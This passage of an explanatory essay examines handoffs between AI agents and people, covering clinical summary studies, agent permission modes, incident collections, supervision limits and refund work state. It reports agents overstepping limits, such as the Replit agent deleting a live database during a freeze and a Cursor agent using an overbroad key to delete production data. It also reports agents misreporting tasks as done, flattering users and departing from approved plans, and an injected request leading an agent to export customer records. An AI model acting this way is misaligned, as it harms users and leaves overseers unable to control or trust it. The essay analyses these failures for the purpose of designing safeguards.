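Hospitals have begun to test using language models, the text-generating AI systems on which agents are built, to write handoff notes. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, studied 1,600 emergency patient records and notes meant for the doctors who would take over on a hospital ward. The model's notes averaged 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.36 for physicians' notes, and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.50. The evaluation found no critical safety risks.

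Emergency staff at another hospital reviewed 50 summaries that GPT-4 had drafted in the I-PASS format in early 2024 and raised safety concerns in 6% of cases. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes the problems as omissions and mischaracterisations, and concludes that people still need to review such drafts. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

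Discharge summaries similarly brief whoever cares for a patient after she leaves the hospital. At a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries, one written by a physician and the other by an AI model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that the model's versions were about as correct and more concise, but less complete. The two clinicians reviewing each pair both trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright.

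The two versions had the same median total score, so a hospital that looked only at this total would conclude that the model wrote as well as its doctors and miss the gap in trust. In a handoff, extra concision may not make up for a missing fact.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found the reverse on completeness. Senior physicians compared summaries of hospital stays drafted by either a model or a physician. After editing, the model-drafted summaries were more complete, by an average of 3 points on a 10-point comparison scale, but contained somewhat more invented material. Reviewers saw no difference in invented material in about 65% of 200 evaluations, preferred the physician's version in 26%, and preferred the model's in under 10%. Most of the differences in the physician's favour were slight.

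The editing may explain why this study and the Dutch one had different results on completeness, though the hospitals, models and kinds of text also differed. If so, a person who knows the patient can add what the model left out, but some invented details remain after that person's review.

Software can also check a note for gaps. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) tested this on notes in SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), another common format. A model trained for the task scored 0.745 out of a possible 1, while a general model given only instructions scored 0.408. The score rose to 0.791 when the software first identified which items a note required. But a language model had written all 5,000 notes, so real ones may be harder. The software also checks only for items on its list, so it is no more likely than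 a form to prompt someone to mention a broken stretcher.

Most of these figures measure clinicians' opinions of a text, not whether the next doctor overlooked less or treated the patient better. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* notes that such work generally summarises a single record and compares the result with clinicians' judgement.

The task also differs from an agent's own handoff because a hospital model summarises work that doctors and nurses did, so somebody who treated the patient can correct the draft. The 6% of summaries that worried emergency staff were read by people who could recognise the problem. When an agent writes about its own work, often nobody else has seen that work.

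### What an agent can copy

An agent can copy much of the written part of a good briefing. It can begin with what needs attention, list what remains to be done, and write contingency plans. For the tenant who is moving house, one plan might read, "If the van company hasn't confirmed by noon, ring the other firm, because the reservation lapses." An agent can also explain why it rejected an option, as the mission controller did with the power unit, and finish a short critical step before it hands over. Researchers have begun to test directly which note formats work for coding agents.

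The agent should also show the person the raw record before or beside its summary. Patterson and colleagues warned in 2004 that automatic logs did not highlight significant changes or unexpected events, and recommended using them to supplement a conversation. A language model can now highlight such events, but it may leave one out. The tenant relies less on the model's choice if she can open the van company's email herself.

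An agent could be better than most human colleagues at answering questions after a handoff. An outgoing dispatcher goes home, but an agent can remain available for days, as long as it keeps its records. The tenant can ask about the deposit when she needs to know, so she doesn't have to think of every question at the start.

The tenant will probably need this more than a doctor would. An incoming doctor has the same training as the outgoing one, so she can learn a lot from a few words about a patient's condition. The tenant may not know what a "provisional reservation" commits her to, or realise that she should ask, so she could learn very little from a two-minute briefing that would work between doctors.

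Questions and restatements are harder to carry over to handoffs with AI agents, because their value depends on the other party. Asking "Do you know that for sure?" is useful when the other person can distinguish what he saw from what he assumed, and his hesitation may be as informative as his answer. An agent can give a confident answer whether it checked something or assumed it, and agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work.

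An agent can compare the tenant's restatement with its notes and correct her if she has misunderstood them. But this tests only whether her understanding matches the agent's. If the agent has recorded the wrong day for the van, the tenant may read the note and say, "So the van comes on the 2nd", and the agent will confirm it. One of them has to check with the van company to discover the mistake.

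## What do AI agents change?

An AI agent reads instructions in ordinary language and chooses its own steps, so nobody could write a manual for it like the one for an autopilot. A pilot can learn from a manual what an autopilot will do in each mode because its designers decided that in advance.

| Property | Airliner's autopilot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of behaviour | About 25 modes, each with defined rules | No complete list of what it might try |
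| Instructions | A target and a mode, such as a climb to 5,000 feet | A sentence, such as "sort out the electricity" |
| Repeating an input | Same state, same response | It may take different steps the second time |
| Keeping an instruction | It holds a target until a pilot or a mode change replaces it | It can lose an early instruction when its software shortens a long conversation |
| Division of the work | A fixed set of components | It may start sub-agents, further agents that do part of the job |
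| Updates | Pilots train for a particular aircraft type | The model may change between one task and the next |

A pilot who sets an autopilot to 5,000 feet knows exactly what he has asked for, but an instruction to an AI agent can be vague. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who give an agent a vague instruction also hand over many decisions about how to carry it out. When they take over from the agent, they may find that it made decisions they didn't know were needed.

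When people instruct agents in ordinary language, they can also come to believe that an agent is in a mode that doesn't exist. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent that a freeze was in force and it must not change anything. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent deleted the company's live database anyway. The founder had good reason to think the agent was in a "change nothing" mode, but the freeze was only a sentence in the conversation. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only influence what the model tries to do.

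Even an instruction that works at first may stop working. The OpenClaw agent from the earlier section reportedly lost its user's instruction to check with her first when it condensed their conversation. A user can still see such an instruction on her screen after the model has lost it.

Sub-agents add handoffs that the user doesn't take part in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents made of several model-driven parts that plan, execute and evaluate. The work can fail because one part doesn't pass on something another part needs. If the tenant's agent gives the post redirection to a sub-agent without telling it her moving date, she may see only the finished form.

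### Settings that act as modes

Unlike an agent's behaviour, its settings can be listed, and many of them are modes.

Claude Code has six permission modes, according to Anthropic's help page *permission modes*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate layers for its coding agent, Codex. One limits what Codex can technically do, and the other determines when it must ask for approval.

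| Setting | Product | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or act | Claude Code | In plan mode the agent researches and proposes changes. Edits normally wait until the user approves the plan. |
| Who reviews actions | Claude Code | In Manual mode the agent asks the user before most edits and commands. In auto mode a second AI model reviews actions instead. |
| Standing approvals | Claude Code | After "Yes, and don't ask again", the agent runs matching commands without a prompt. |
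| Reach | Codex | It can only inspect files, or also edit a working folder, or act without restrictions. |
| Place | Codex | In the cloud it runs in a sealed-off environment without access to the user's own computer. |

A Codex user has to know the state of both layers to predict whether Codex will stop before a risky step. Someone who remembers that it asks for approval may forget that it asks only for certain actions.

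Claude Code has some of the features that caused trouble in cockpits. Pressing Shift+Tab in plan mode usually leaves the mode, but if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. Approving a plan also changes the mode for the rest of the session, and the menu offers different modes depending on how the user started the program.

An update can also change the mode. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies another mode. Some users on earlier versions started in Manual mode. A person who has never chosen a mode may therefore find after an update that the agent no longer asks her before it acts. The program shows a notice at the top of the first such session, and the status bar always shows the current mode. A notice that appears once is weak protection, given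 how many mode changes pilots miss on their displays.

Memory is another such setting, and switching it off may do less than users expect. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which ChatGPT began using first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even for users who had disabled memory and personalisation.

The manuals describe how the settings work, but not how many people misunderstand them. Finding that out would require experiments like those Sarter and Woods ran with pilots.

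### Checking one standing approval

Rushby's comparison of two state machines, which he applied to an autopilot, also works for a single setting. The following example uses Claude Code's documented rules for approvals in Manual mode, but the user's mental model is invented.

When a user lets Anthropic's software make further file edits without asking, that permission ends with the session. But if she chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, the software saves a rule that normally covers all future sessions in that project. A user who has learned from file edits that approvals end with the session may assume the same about commands.

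| State before the event | User chooses "don't ask again" | A new session begins | User deletes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: asks first | runs without asking | no change | – |
| Claude Code: runs without asking | – | no change | asks first |
| User's model: asks first | runs without asking | no change | no change |
| User's model: runs without asking | – | asks first | asks first |

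The software and her mental model of it both start in "asks first", and both move to "runs without asking" when she gives her approval. When a new session begins, her mental model returns to "asks first" but the software stays in "runs without asking". She now expects the software to ask before it acts, but it won't. The missing question is easy to overlook, much as the pilots overlooked the symbols that disappeared when the glideslope failed.

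This may be harmless if the command still does what it did when she approved it. But the rule matches the command's text, and somebody may since have changed what the tests do.

A designer could make command approvals end with the session too. The two machines would then match, but the user would have to answer more prompts and might stop reading them. Another fix is to list the standing approvals whenever a session begins. Claude Code already has a dialog that lists every rule and the file it comes from, but the user has to think to open it.

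The reverse mistake is much less serious. A user who thinks her approval of file edits is permanent will learn that it isn't when the agent asks her again. A designer who finds several disagreements should therefore start with those where the agent acts when the user expects it to wait.

### What programmers think their assistants can do

Chat logs give some evidence of what people believe about AI systems. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python, in which the assistant could only read and write text. In 450 of these conversations, at least one request presupposed an ability the assistant lacked, such as opening a web page, running code or remembering an earlier session.

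The assistant often failed to correct the user and explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. Among the most common misconceptions, it refused least often when a false answer was easiest to make up. A person who sends a link and gets a plausible summary has no reason to doubt that the assistant read the page. Pilots using the autopilot at least learned about their mistakes when the aircraft did something unexpected.

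Some users in the logs may have been testing the assistant without believing it could comply. The logs also date from 2023 and 2024, and many current assistants can search the web and run code, so the particular misconceptions are partly out of date. But capabilities still vary between products that look alike. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a tool for running Python that OpenAI first offered only to some paying subscribers, so the same expectation was right for some users and wrong for others.

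An agent may also deny an ability that it has, so asking it what it can do is unreliable. A Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection reported that an agent claimed it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail.

### When a better model makes the team worse

People usually learn from experience where they can rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a score for this. It asks how many of the old model's successes the new model keeps:

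compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right.

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new mistakes and 0 if it fails in every case the old one got right.

In one example, a doctor uses an AI system that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes mistakes about elderly patients.

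Suppose there are 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old model is right about all 200 elderly patients and 750 of the other 800. The doctor accepts its advice on the elderly patients and checks the rest herself. The new model is right about all 800 younger patients but wrong about 20 elderly ones. It is right in 980 cases, up from 950, but the doctor still accepts its advice on elderly patients. If her own checks are correct, she now acts on 20 wrong predictions, compared with none before.

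The compatibility score is 930/950, or about 0.98, overall, but only 180/200, or 0.90, among the elderly patients. A high overall score can therefore hide the new mistakes that matter most, because they occur in cases the user no longer checks.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in an online game where players judged 150 objects with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money if they had the computer work out the answer reliably. They could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. After half the objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%.

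When the update introduced mistakes on objects the AI had previously judged correctly, players did worse than those who had kept the less accurate version. They did better when it only removed mistakes. Players recovered once they had learned the new pattern. The game was simple and gave immediate feedback on every answer. People who use agents may not discover a mistake for weeks, so they would probably recover more slowly.

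Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues retrained models for three real prediction tasks on 5,000 examples instead of 200. All the models improved, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised the scores, and the first gains came with little loss of accuracy.

The score works less well for agents. It requires cases with a right answer, but a task such as arranging a house move has many acceptable outcomes. An agent's results also vary between runs. If an agent succeeds nine times out of ten on every test task, comparing two runs of the same agent, with no update between them, gives an expected score of about 0.9. A company would have to run each task many times to tell a real drop in reliability from chance. It could then at least tell users which kinds of task had become less reliable,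 which they can't learn from an announcement of higher average accuracy.

### The 695 incidents

The collection by Wang and colleagues, cited earlier for failed stop commands, is the broadest record of what goes wrong between people and agents. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases, mostly because no agent was involved or because the harm didn't arise between the agent and people, which left 695 cases.

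The incidents were sorted into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to several. All 12 kinds occurred at both low autonomy (453 incidents) and high autonomy (242 incidents).

"Limited visibility" is the kind closest to mode confusion. In these incidents, users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. Wang and colleagues found 38, split evenly between low and high autonomy. At low autonomy, users usually missed one action or setting, as when an Amazon Alexa recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, they more often missed a whole stretch of work. For example, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to tidy a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

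Wang and colleagues warn that their counts don't show how common failures are. Severe cases, consumer products and English-language news are probably overrepresented, and unnoticed failures go unreported. This particularly affects the count for limited visibility, because few people witness those failures. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category.

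Differences between the two levels of autonomy may come from newer products or changing news coverage, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of those at high autonomy are recent. The collection is good evidence that certain failures happen and shows how they unfold, but designers can't use it to determine which failures to expect most often.

### Nine seconds

Some failures happen too fast for a person to take over. In the nine-second database deletion mentioned earlier, at the company PocketOS, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment. It found an access key that someone had issued for managing web addresses, but the key also gave it control over the live system. The agent used the key to delete the database and the backups stored with it.

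Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to notice the command, realise that it affected the live database, and stop the program. People in Lu, Coster and de Winter's experiment needed about that long just to work out where the cars were, so even a very good display would probably not have helped.

Such failures can come from missing approval steps as well as from speed. At a financial firm, an attacker disguised a request as routine administration and got an agent to export 45,000 customer records. The agent needed no approval for the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left. An approval step would have given a human time to intervene, however fast the agent was.

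At PocketOS, the simplest protection would have been a narrower key, one that could not delete a database at all.

### Failures that users don't notice

Incident databases mostly contain dramatic cases. Mittal and colleagues looked for everyday ones in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 4,367 posts about an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect, then sorted these failures into 23 categories.

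In the largest category, 15.4% of the reported failures, the agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored instructions in 13.0% of the failures and departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved, in 11.5%. Departing from the plan is especially bad if the user later takes over, because the plan is often all she has to go on for work she didn't watch, and it may be wrong without her knowing.

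Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios of these failures. The users thought the failures they rated as more severe were also harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than users who only found it plausible did.

Participants' unaided memories were a poor guide to the failures they had experienced. At first, only about half could describe a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who read the scenario about it had experienced it. Simply asking people what goes wrong with their agents will therefore miss a lot. How often a failure appeared on Reddit also had no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

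The ratings also have limits. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and they rated how noticeable a failure would be, which is different from noticing it during real work. They also can't report failures they never discovered, which would, if anything, make hidden failures look rarer than they are.

### Too long to watch, too short to leave

Many agent turns last a few minutes, an awkward length of time to wait. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. One said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but many found the record of its reasoning hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and several reported losing the thread of the original task.

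An agent's task continues while its user is away, unlike the suspended tasks that Altmann and Trafton studied. The user also has to keep wondering whether the task needs her attention.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat beside the agent's window that points out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a test, 16 people spent less time away from the task and felt less scattered with Sidecar than without it. Some noticed gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished result. But participants reported more mental effort, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

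The study measured how people felt and where they spent their time, and Sidecar gave them something to do during waits of a few minutes. The study doesn't show whether they could have taken over the work more successfully, or whether anyone would keep reading such suggestions for an hour.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

The obvious way to use waiting time is to start another agent. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate how far this can go with a ratio called fan-out:

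fan-out = time an agent can be left alone / time each intervention takes.

If an agent works for 20 minutes before it needs help, and helping takes 2 minutes, one person can keep roughly 10 agents running by helping the others while each one works.

But the 2 minutes may cover only the answer. The person first has to recall what this agent is working on and find out what it has done. If that takes another 3 minutes, each intervention lasts 5 minutes and the fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

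Longer runs don't necessarily solve the problem, because the person has more to catch up on. Suppose, with invented figures, that she needs one minute of catching up for every five minutes the agent has worked, plus two minutes to answer. A 10-minute run would then take four minutes of her time, and a 60-minute run would take 14.

| Time the agent works alone | Fan-out without catching up | Fan-out with catching up |
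|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 4.3 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 4.8 |

If catching up takes a share r of the time an agent has worked, a person can supervise at most 1/r agents, however long the agents work. When catching up takes a fifth of that time, the limit is five. Halving the catch-up time would let her supervise up to ten, while making the agents more independent would help much less. A good handoff therefore matters more as agents get better at working alone. The exception is when she accepts the results without catching up, but then she is no longer really supervising the agents.

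The ratio is also optimistic because it assumes that only one agent needs help at a time, when in practice two may ask at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, where each answer delays every other task waiting for her. In the model, adding a task can reverse which of two others she should answer first. The paper recommends coordinating the questions centrally, and allowing agents both to keep working after they ask and to withdraw questions they resolve themselves. It also concludes that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention, since an agent that can withdraw its questions may ask more of them and still do better overall. These results come from a mathematical model in which the person is either available or not, and never gets tired or forgets what an agent was doing.

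*ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of programmers working with parallel coding agents, separately measures how many agents they felt able to supervise and the most they ran at once. The distinction is useful because a person can start 10 agents with a few clicks whether or not she can follow them.

### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". Checking an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. People who delegate a task get less practice at it, and people who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them. As in Bainbridge's irony, the more people rely on agents, the less able they are to notice when one goes wrong.

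With AI agents, unlike industrial plants, companies may use people's approvals to train and evaluate their models. If a tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary and the approval counts as a success, training then favours more summaries of that kind. This can happen without the agent aiming to deceive anyone. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but haven't measured it in a deployed agent.

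Some interviews support the first part of the argument. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Others described checking less without noticing at the time, and one recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". A fatal crash in Wang and colleagues' collection is an extreme example of inattention. On his last trip, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on, despite 13 warnings.

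The best reply is that paying less attention can be sensible, and that good tools can draw people's attention back when it matters. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* didn't think every task needed close checking, and adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. The tenant loses little by ignoring how her agent words a message to the cleaner, as long as she reads the electricity contract. On this view, she needs a clear account of the work at the few points where she has to decide something, and doesn't need to stay alert the rest of the time.

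Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their proposals are tools of this kind, such as letting people review related actions together. But they consider tools insufficient. Judging an explanation takes the same abilities that are fading, and a better interface can't make up for a long shift or a manager who rewards fast approvals. They also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use with reasonable caution. Search engine users only have to judge results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions, often as part of a plan they must keep in mind.

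The reply seems more convincing for attention than for skill. A good summary may let someone who hasn't been following the work catch up in a few minutes, but no summary will restore a programmer's lost ability to judge code. People also need to notice that a decision is important before they can give it more attention, and the interviews suggest that they don't always do so.

How much skill people lose by using agents is unclear. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues gather comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from self-reports. None of the studies they describe follows agents' users for months and then tests how well they take over. One of their proposals could supply part of this evidence by having an employer plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many the overseer catches, which would show whether she gets worse at catching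 them over time. As they acknowledge, this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the record to judge her performance.

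## What state of the work must be carried across?

Even an alert and skilled person will take over badly if the record of the work is wrong. Suppose an online shop has lost 40 parcels and tells its agent to refund £30 to each customer. The agent works down the list, but its requests for customers 11 and 18 time out without a reply, so nobody knows whether those two got their money. After customer 25 the agent stops and leaves the shop's manager a note: "23 of 40 done."

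The count is correct, but the manager could still make either of two mistakes. If she looks up the 23 confirmed refunds and pays the other 17 customers, she may pay customers 11 and 18 twice. If she assumes the agent finished the first 23 names and starts at number 24, she will pay customers 24 and 25 twice, and customers 11 and 18 may never get their refunds.

The note divides the refunds into done and not done, but 23 are confirmed, 2 are uncertain and 15 have not been started. An action's outcome is uncertain when somebody has sent the request but nobody has confirmed its effect. The example assumes the payment company pays again for every repeated request, though some real services recognise a second refund for the same order and ignore it.

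### Nine parts, and a note that includes them

The work state of this job has at least nine parts, and leaving out any of them can cause a different mistake.

| Part of the work state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Goal and limits | The manager also refunds the delivery charge, or exceeds a spending limit she didn't know about. |
| Confirmed effects | She pays customers who already have their money. |
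| Uncertain outcomes | She treats a timeout as a failure and pays twice, or as a success and leaves the customer unpaid. |
| Remaining duties | She sends the last 15 refunds but doesn't know that each customer should also get an email. |
| What can be undone | She takes less care because she thinks she can cancel a mistaken refund. |
| Permissions held | The agent can still send refunds, and carries on while she is sending them too. |
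| Promises to third parties | The agent told customer 31 that her money would arrive by Friday, and nobody makes sure that it does. |
| Deadlines | She leaves the uncertain refunds until it is no longer safe to resend them. |
| Evidence for each claim | She can't tell which refunds the payment company confirmed and which the agent only assumed, so she has to trust all 23 or check all 23. |

A better note would cover all nine. It needs one technical term, "key", meaning a label that lets the payment company recognise a repeated request.

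> **Refunds for lost parcels, Tuesday 14:20**
> **Customers 11 and 18 should not be refunded through the website, because they could be paid twice.** The agent requested £30 for each of them, at 14:05 and 14:08, and got no reply. At 14:20 the payment company listed neither refund, but both may still go through. The saved requests are safe to resend with their original keys until 14:00 on Wednesday. After that, the payment company needs to confirm what happened before anyone pays. The agent has refunded £30 each to customers 1–10, 12–17 and 19–25 and emailed them; the payment company's confirmation numbers are attached. Customers 26–40 still need refunds, and each remaining customer needs an email once the payment company confirms the refund. Customer 31 was promised her money by Friday, so her refund has to go out by Wednesday evening; the agent's email to her is attached. Each customer may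 receive only one refund of £30. The agent stopped because its 25 requests may add up to £750, the most it may spend without approval. Nobody can cancel a refund or an email that has gone out, so the shop would have to ask the customer for the money back. The agent can still send refunds but is waiting for the manager, who can revoke its access in the shop's settings.

Like an I-PASS briefing, the note starts with what needs attention. Nobody has tested this list of parts, but it overlaps with the handoff list proposed in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That list includes the requests with their identifiers, known effects, possibilities that remain open, remaining obligations, permitted next actions and resources already used.

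Yang and Ma define work state more narrowly, as a task's stored content plus whatever someone is working on, such as an open page or a selected paragraph. They propose keeping all of it as text that people and agents can both read and edit. This would suit two parties editing a document, but the most important facts about the refunds are in the payment company's records, which the shop doesn't control.

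### Why the manager can't simply check

The manager would naturally look next for customer 11's refund in the payment company's list. If it is there, she can leave it alone. If it isn't, the request may have failed, may still be on its way, or may have gone through without showing up in the list yet.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works through these three cases for agents that do software tasks, such as filing a bug report. Applying its scoring to customer 11 gives the following number of refunds.

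| What the manager does | The request had failed | It was still on its way | It had gone through unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resends it with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resends it with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't resend it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She can't see which column she is in. In Liu and colleagues' rule, a retry is therefore justified only if

a valid key protects it, or in every case that fits the evidence, the first request has ended and had no effect.

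A missing entry in the list doesn't meet the second condition, because it fits all three columns. If she resends the refund without the key and the first request had in fact failed, the customer gets the right amount, but only by luck. Someone who judged her method by the result would conclude that it was safe. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose success at a task can hide an unsafe method.

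Checking before a retry prevents many duplicates, as that paper also found, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't prevent all of them. Suppose someone relies only on checks to decide whether to resend a refund. If the first request failed, she must eventually send it again, or the customer will never be paid. But a request that is only slow could take effect after the longest time she would wait. Until it does, she sees exactly what she would see if it had failed, so she sends the refund again and the customer gets two.

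Waiting solves the problem only if the payment company guarantees a maximum processing time. The earliest safe moment to check is then

time of the request + longest processing time + longest delay before the list shows it.

If these delays are at most 10 and 3 minutes, the manager can rely on the list at 14:18 for a request sent at 14:05. Li notes that few services publish such limits.

He also tested how agents deal with the problem, in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same models repeated the action in 56% of runs. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again still produced a duplicate. Almost all had waited for the list to catch up, which didn't help because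 the request had not yet taken effect.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so "done" in an agent's note is poor evidence that each customer was paid only once. A confirmation number from the payment company for each refund is better evidence, as long as somebody also checks that no customer has two.

The strongest models duplicated more unprotected actions when they could look up the result (about 30%) than when they couldn't (13%). When they couldn't, they asked a human in 87% of cases. But the human in the simulation could see what had happened to every request that had returned an error. The shop's manager can't see that, so handing her the problem doesn't solve it unless the note includes whom to ask.

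### How a key makes a repeat harmless

Such a label is usually called an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

1. Before the first attempt, the agent's software creates a key for this refund, such as "lost-parcel-11", and saves it.
2. It sends the key along with the request.
3. The payment company stores the key when it accepts the request.
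4. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company finds the stored entry. It returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again.

This also works if the first request is slow and arrives second. Whichever arrives first pays the customer, and the other has no effect.

The protection works only if the payment company supports keys and stores them for long enough. The note's deadline of 14:00 on Wednesday assumes that the company keeps them for 24 hours. After that, the company would treat a resend as a new refund.

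The person or agent who resends the request must also reuse its original key. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end.

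This is easy to get wrong at a handoff because the manager will probably use the refund button on the payment company's website. The website doesn't have the agent's key and would create a new request, so the note includes a warning not to use it for customers 11 and 18. The shop's software should give her a button that resends the saved request.

Another agent can also pick the wrong key if the record contains two. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the description was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. All three ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold in normal use. Still, it is a reason to list only one key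 per refund and label it plainly.

### Why restoring a checkpoint doesn't bring the money back

The shop needs its own record of what the agent did. The most basic kind is an event log, a list that the software only adds entries to. To be useful after a crash, the log needs an entry before each action as well as after it. For example, the software writes that it is about to refund customer 11, sends the request, and then writes down the reply. If an entry has no reply, the outcome is uncertain. If the software wrote to the log only after a reply, a crash after sending the request but before logging the reply would leave no trace of the request.

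A checkpoint is a saved copy of the recorded state, so the software can resume without going through the whole log. Suppose the software saved one after customer 10 and crashed after customer 25. After a restore, the agent's record shows 10 customers paid and 30 to go. But the payment company has already paid 13 of those 30, and those 13 have received their emails.

Restoring the checkpoint changed only the shop's record, not the payments already made. An agent that continues from this record without keys will pay the 13 customers a second time, which will cost the shop £390. Paying customers 11 and 18 could add another £60 to that cost.

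Keys don't automatically prevent this. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and state, an agent writes slightly different requests after a restore, so outside services treat them as new. The remedy it describes is to record irreversible effects and reuse the recorded results instead of resending the requests. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed offered any way to roll back.

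Current software for building agents leaves much of this to the developer. In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, a developer divides the work into blocks called nodes. When a node needs an answer from a person, the software saves a checkpoint and can wait indefinitely, but once the answer comes, it restarts the node from the beginning. If the node refunds customer 26 and then asks the manager whether to continue, it will refund customer 26 again when she says yes.

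LangChain warns about this in its documentation and advises developers to put such actions after the question or in a separate node, or to make them safe to repeat. After a long pause, the agent should also look up prices, stock and rules again before it changes anything. If it has submitted a job to an outside system for approval, it should save the job's identifier before pausing so that it can check on that job when it resumes instead of submitting a new one.

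Google's Agent Development Kit instead restores the results of finished actions from the event log and runs the interrupted action again. This would keep the 23 confirmed refunds from being issued twice, but not a refund whose reply never came. Google warns that actions may run more than once and that developers need to prevent duplicates themselves for actions such as purchases. Temporal's *Google ADK integration* adds a more thorough history, with a separate entry for each model call and outside action, which the software can replay after a crash.

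It can also be hard to tell from a log where a job stands. Google's *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* recommends storing progress as a named step, so that the agent doesn't have to work it out from old messages. Its example is a new employee's first weeks, with steps such as "documents signed" and "hardware delivered". For the refunds, a developer would have to add a step for "sent, result unknown", or the software would put the two uncertain refunds in one of the other groups.

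### Repairing what can't be undone

If a customer does get two refunds, the shop can try to offset the second with a new action, called a compensating action. Here, the shop would charge her £30 or ask her to send the money back.

Like any other action, this can fail or time out, and it may need a permission the agent doesn't have. An agent allowed to send refunds may well not be allowed to charge customers. If the charge times out, the shop has another uncertain outcome as well as the mistake.

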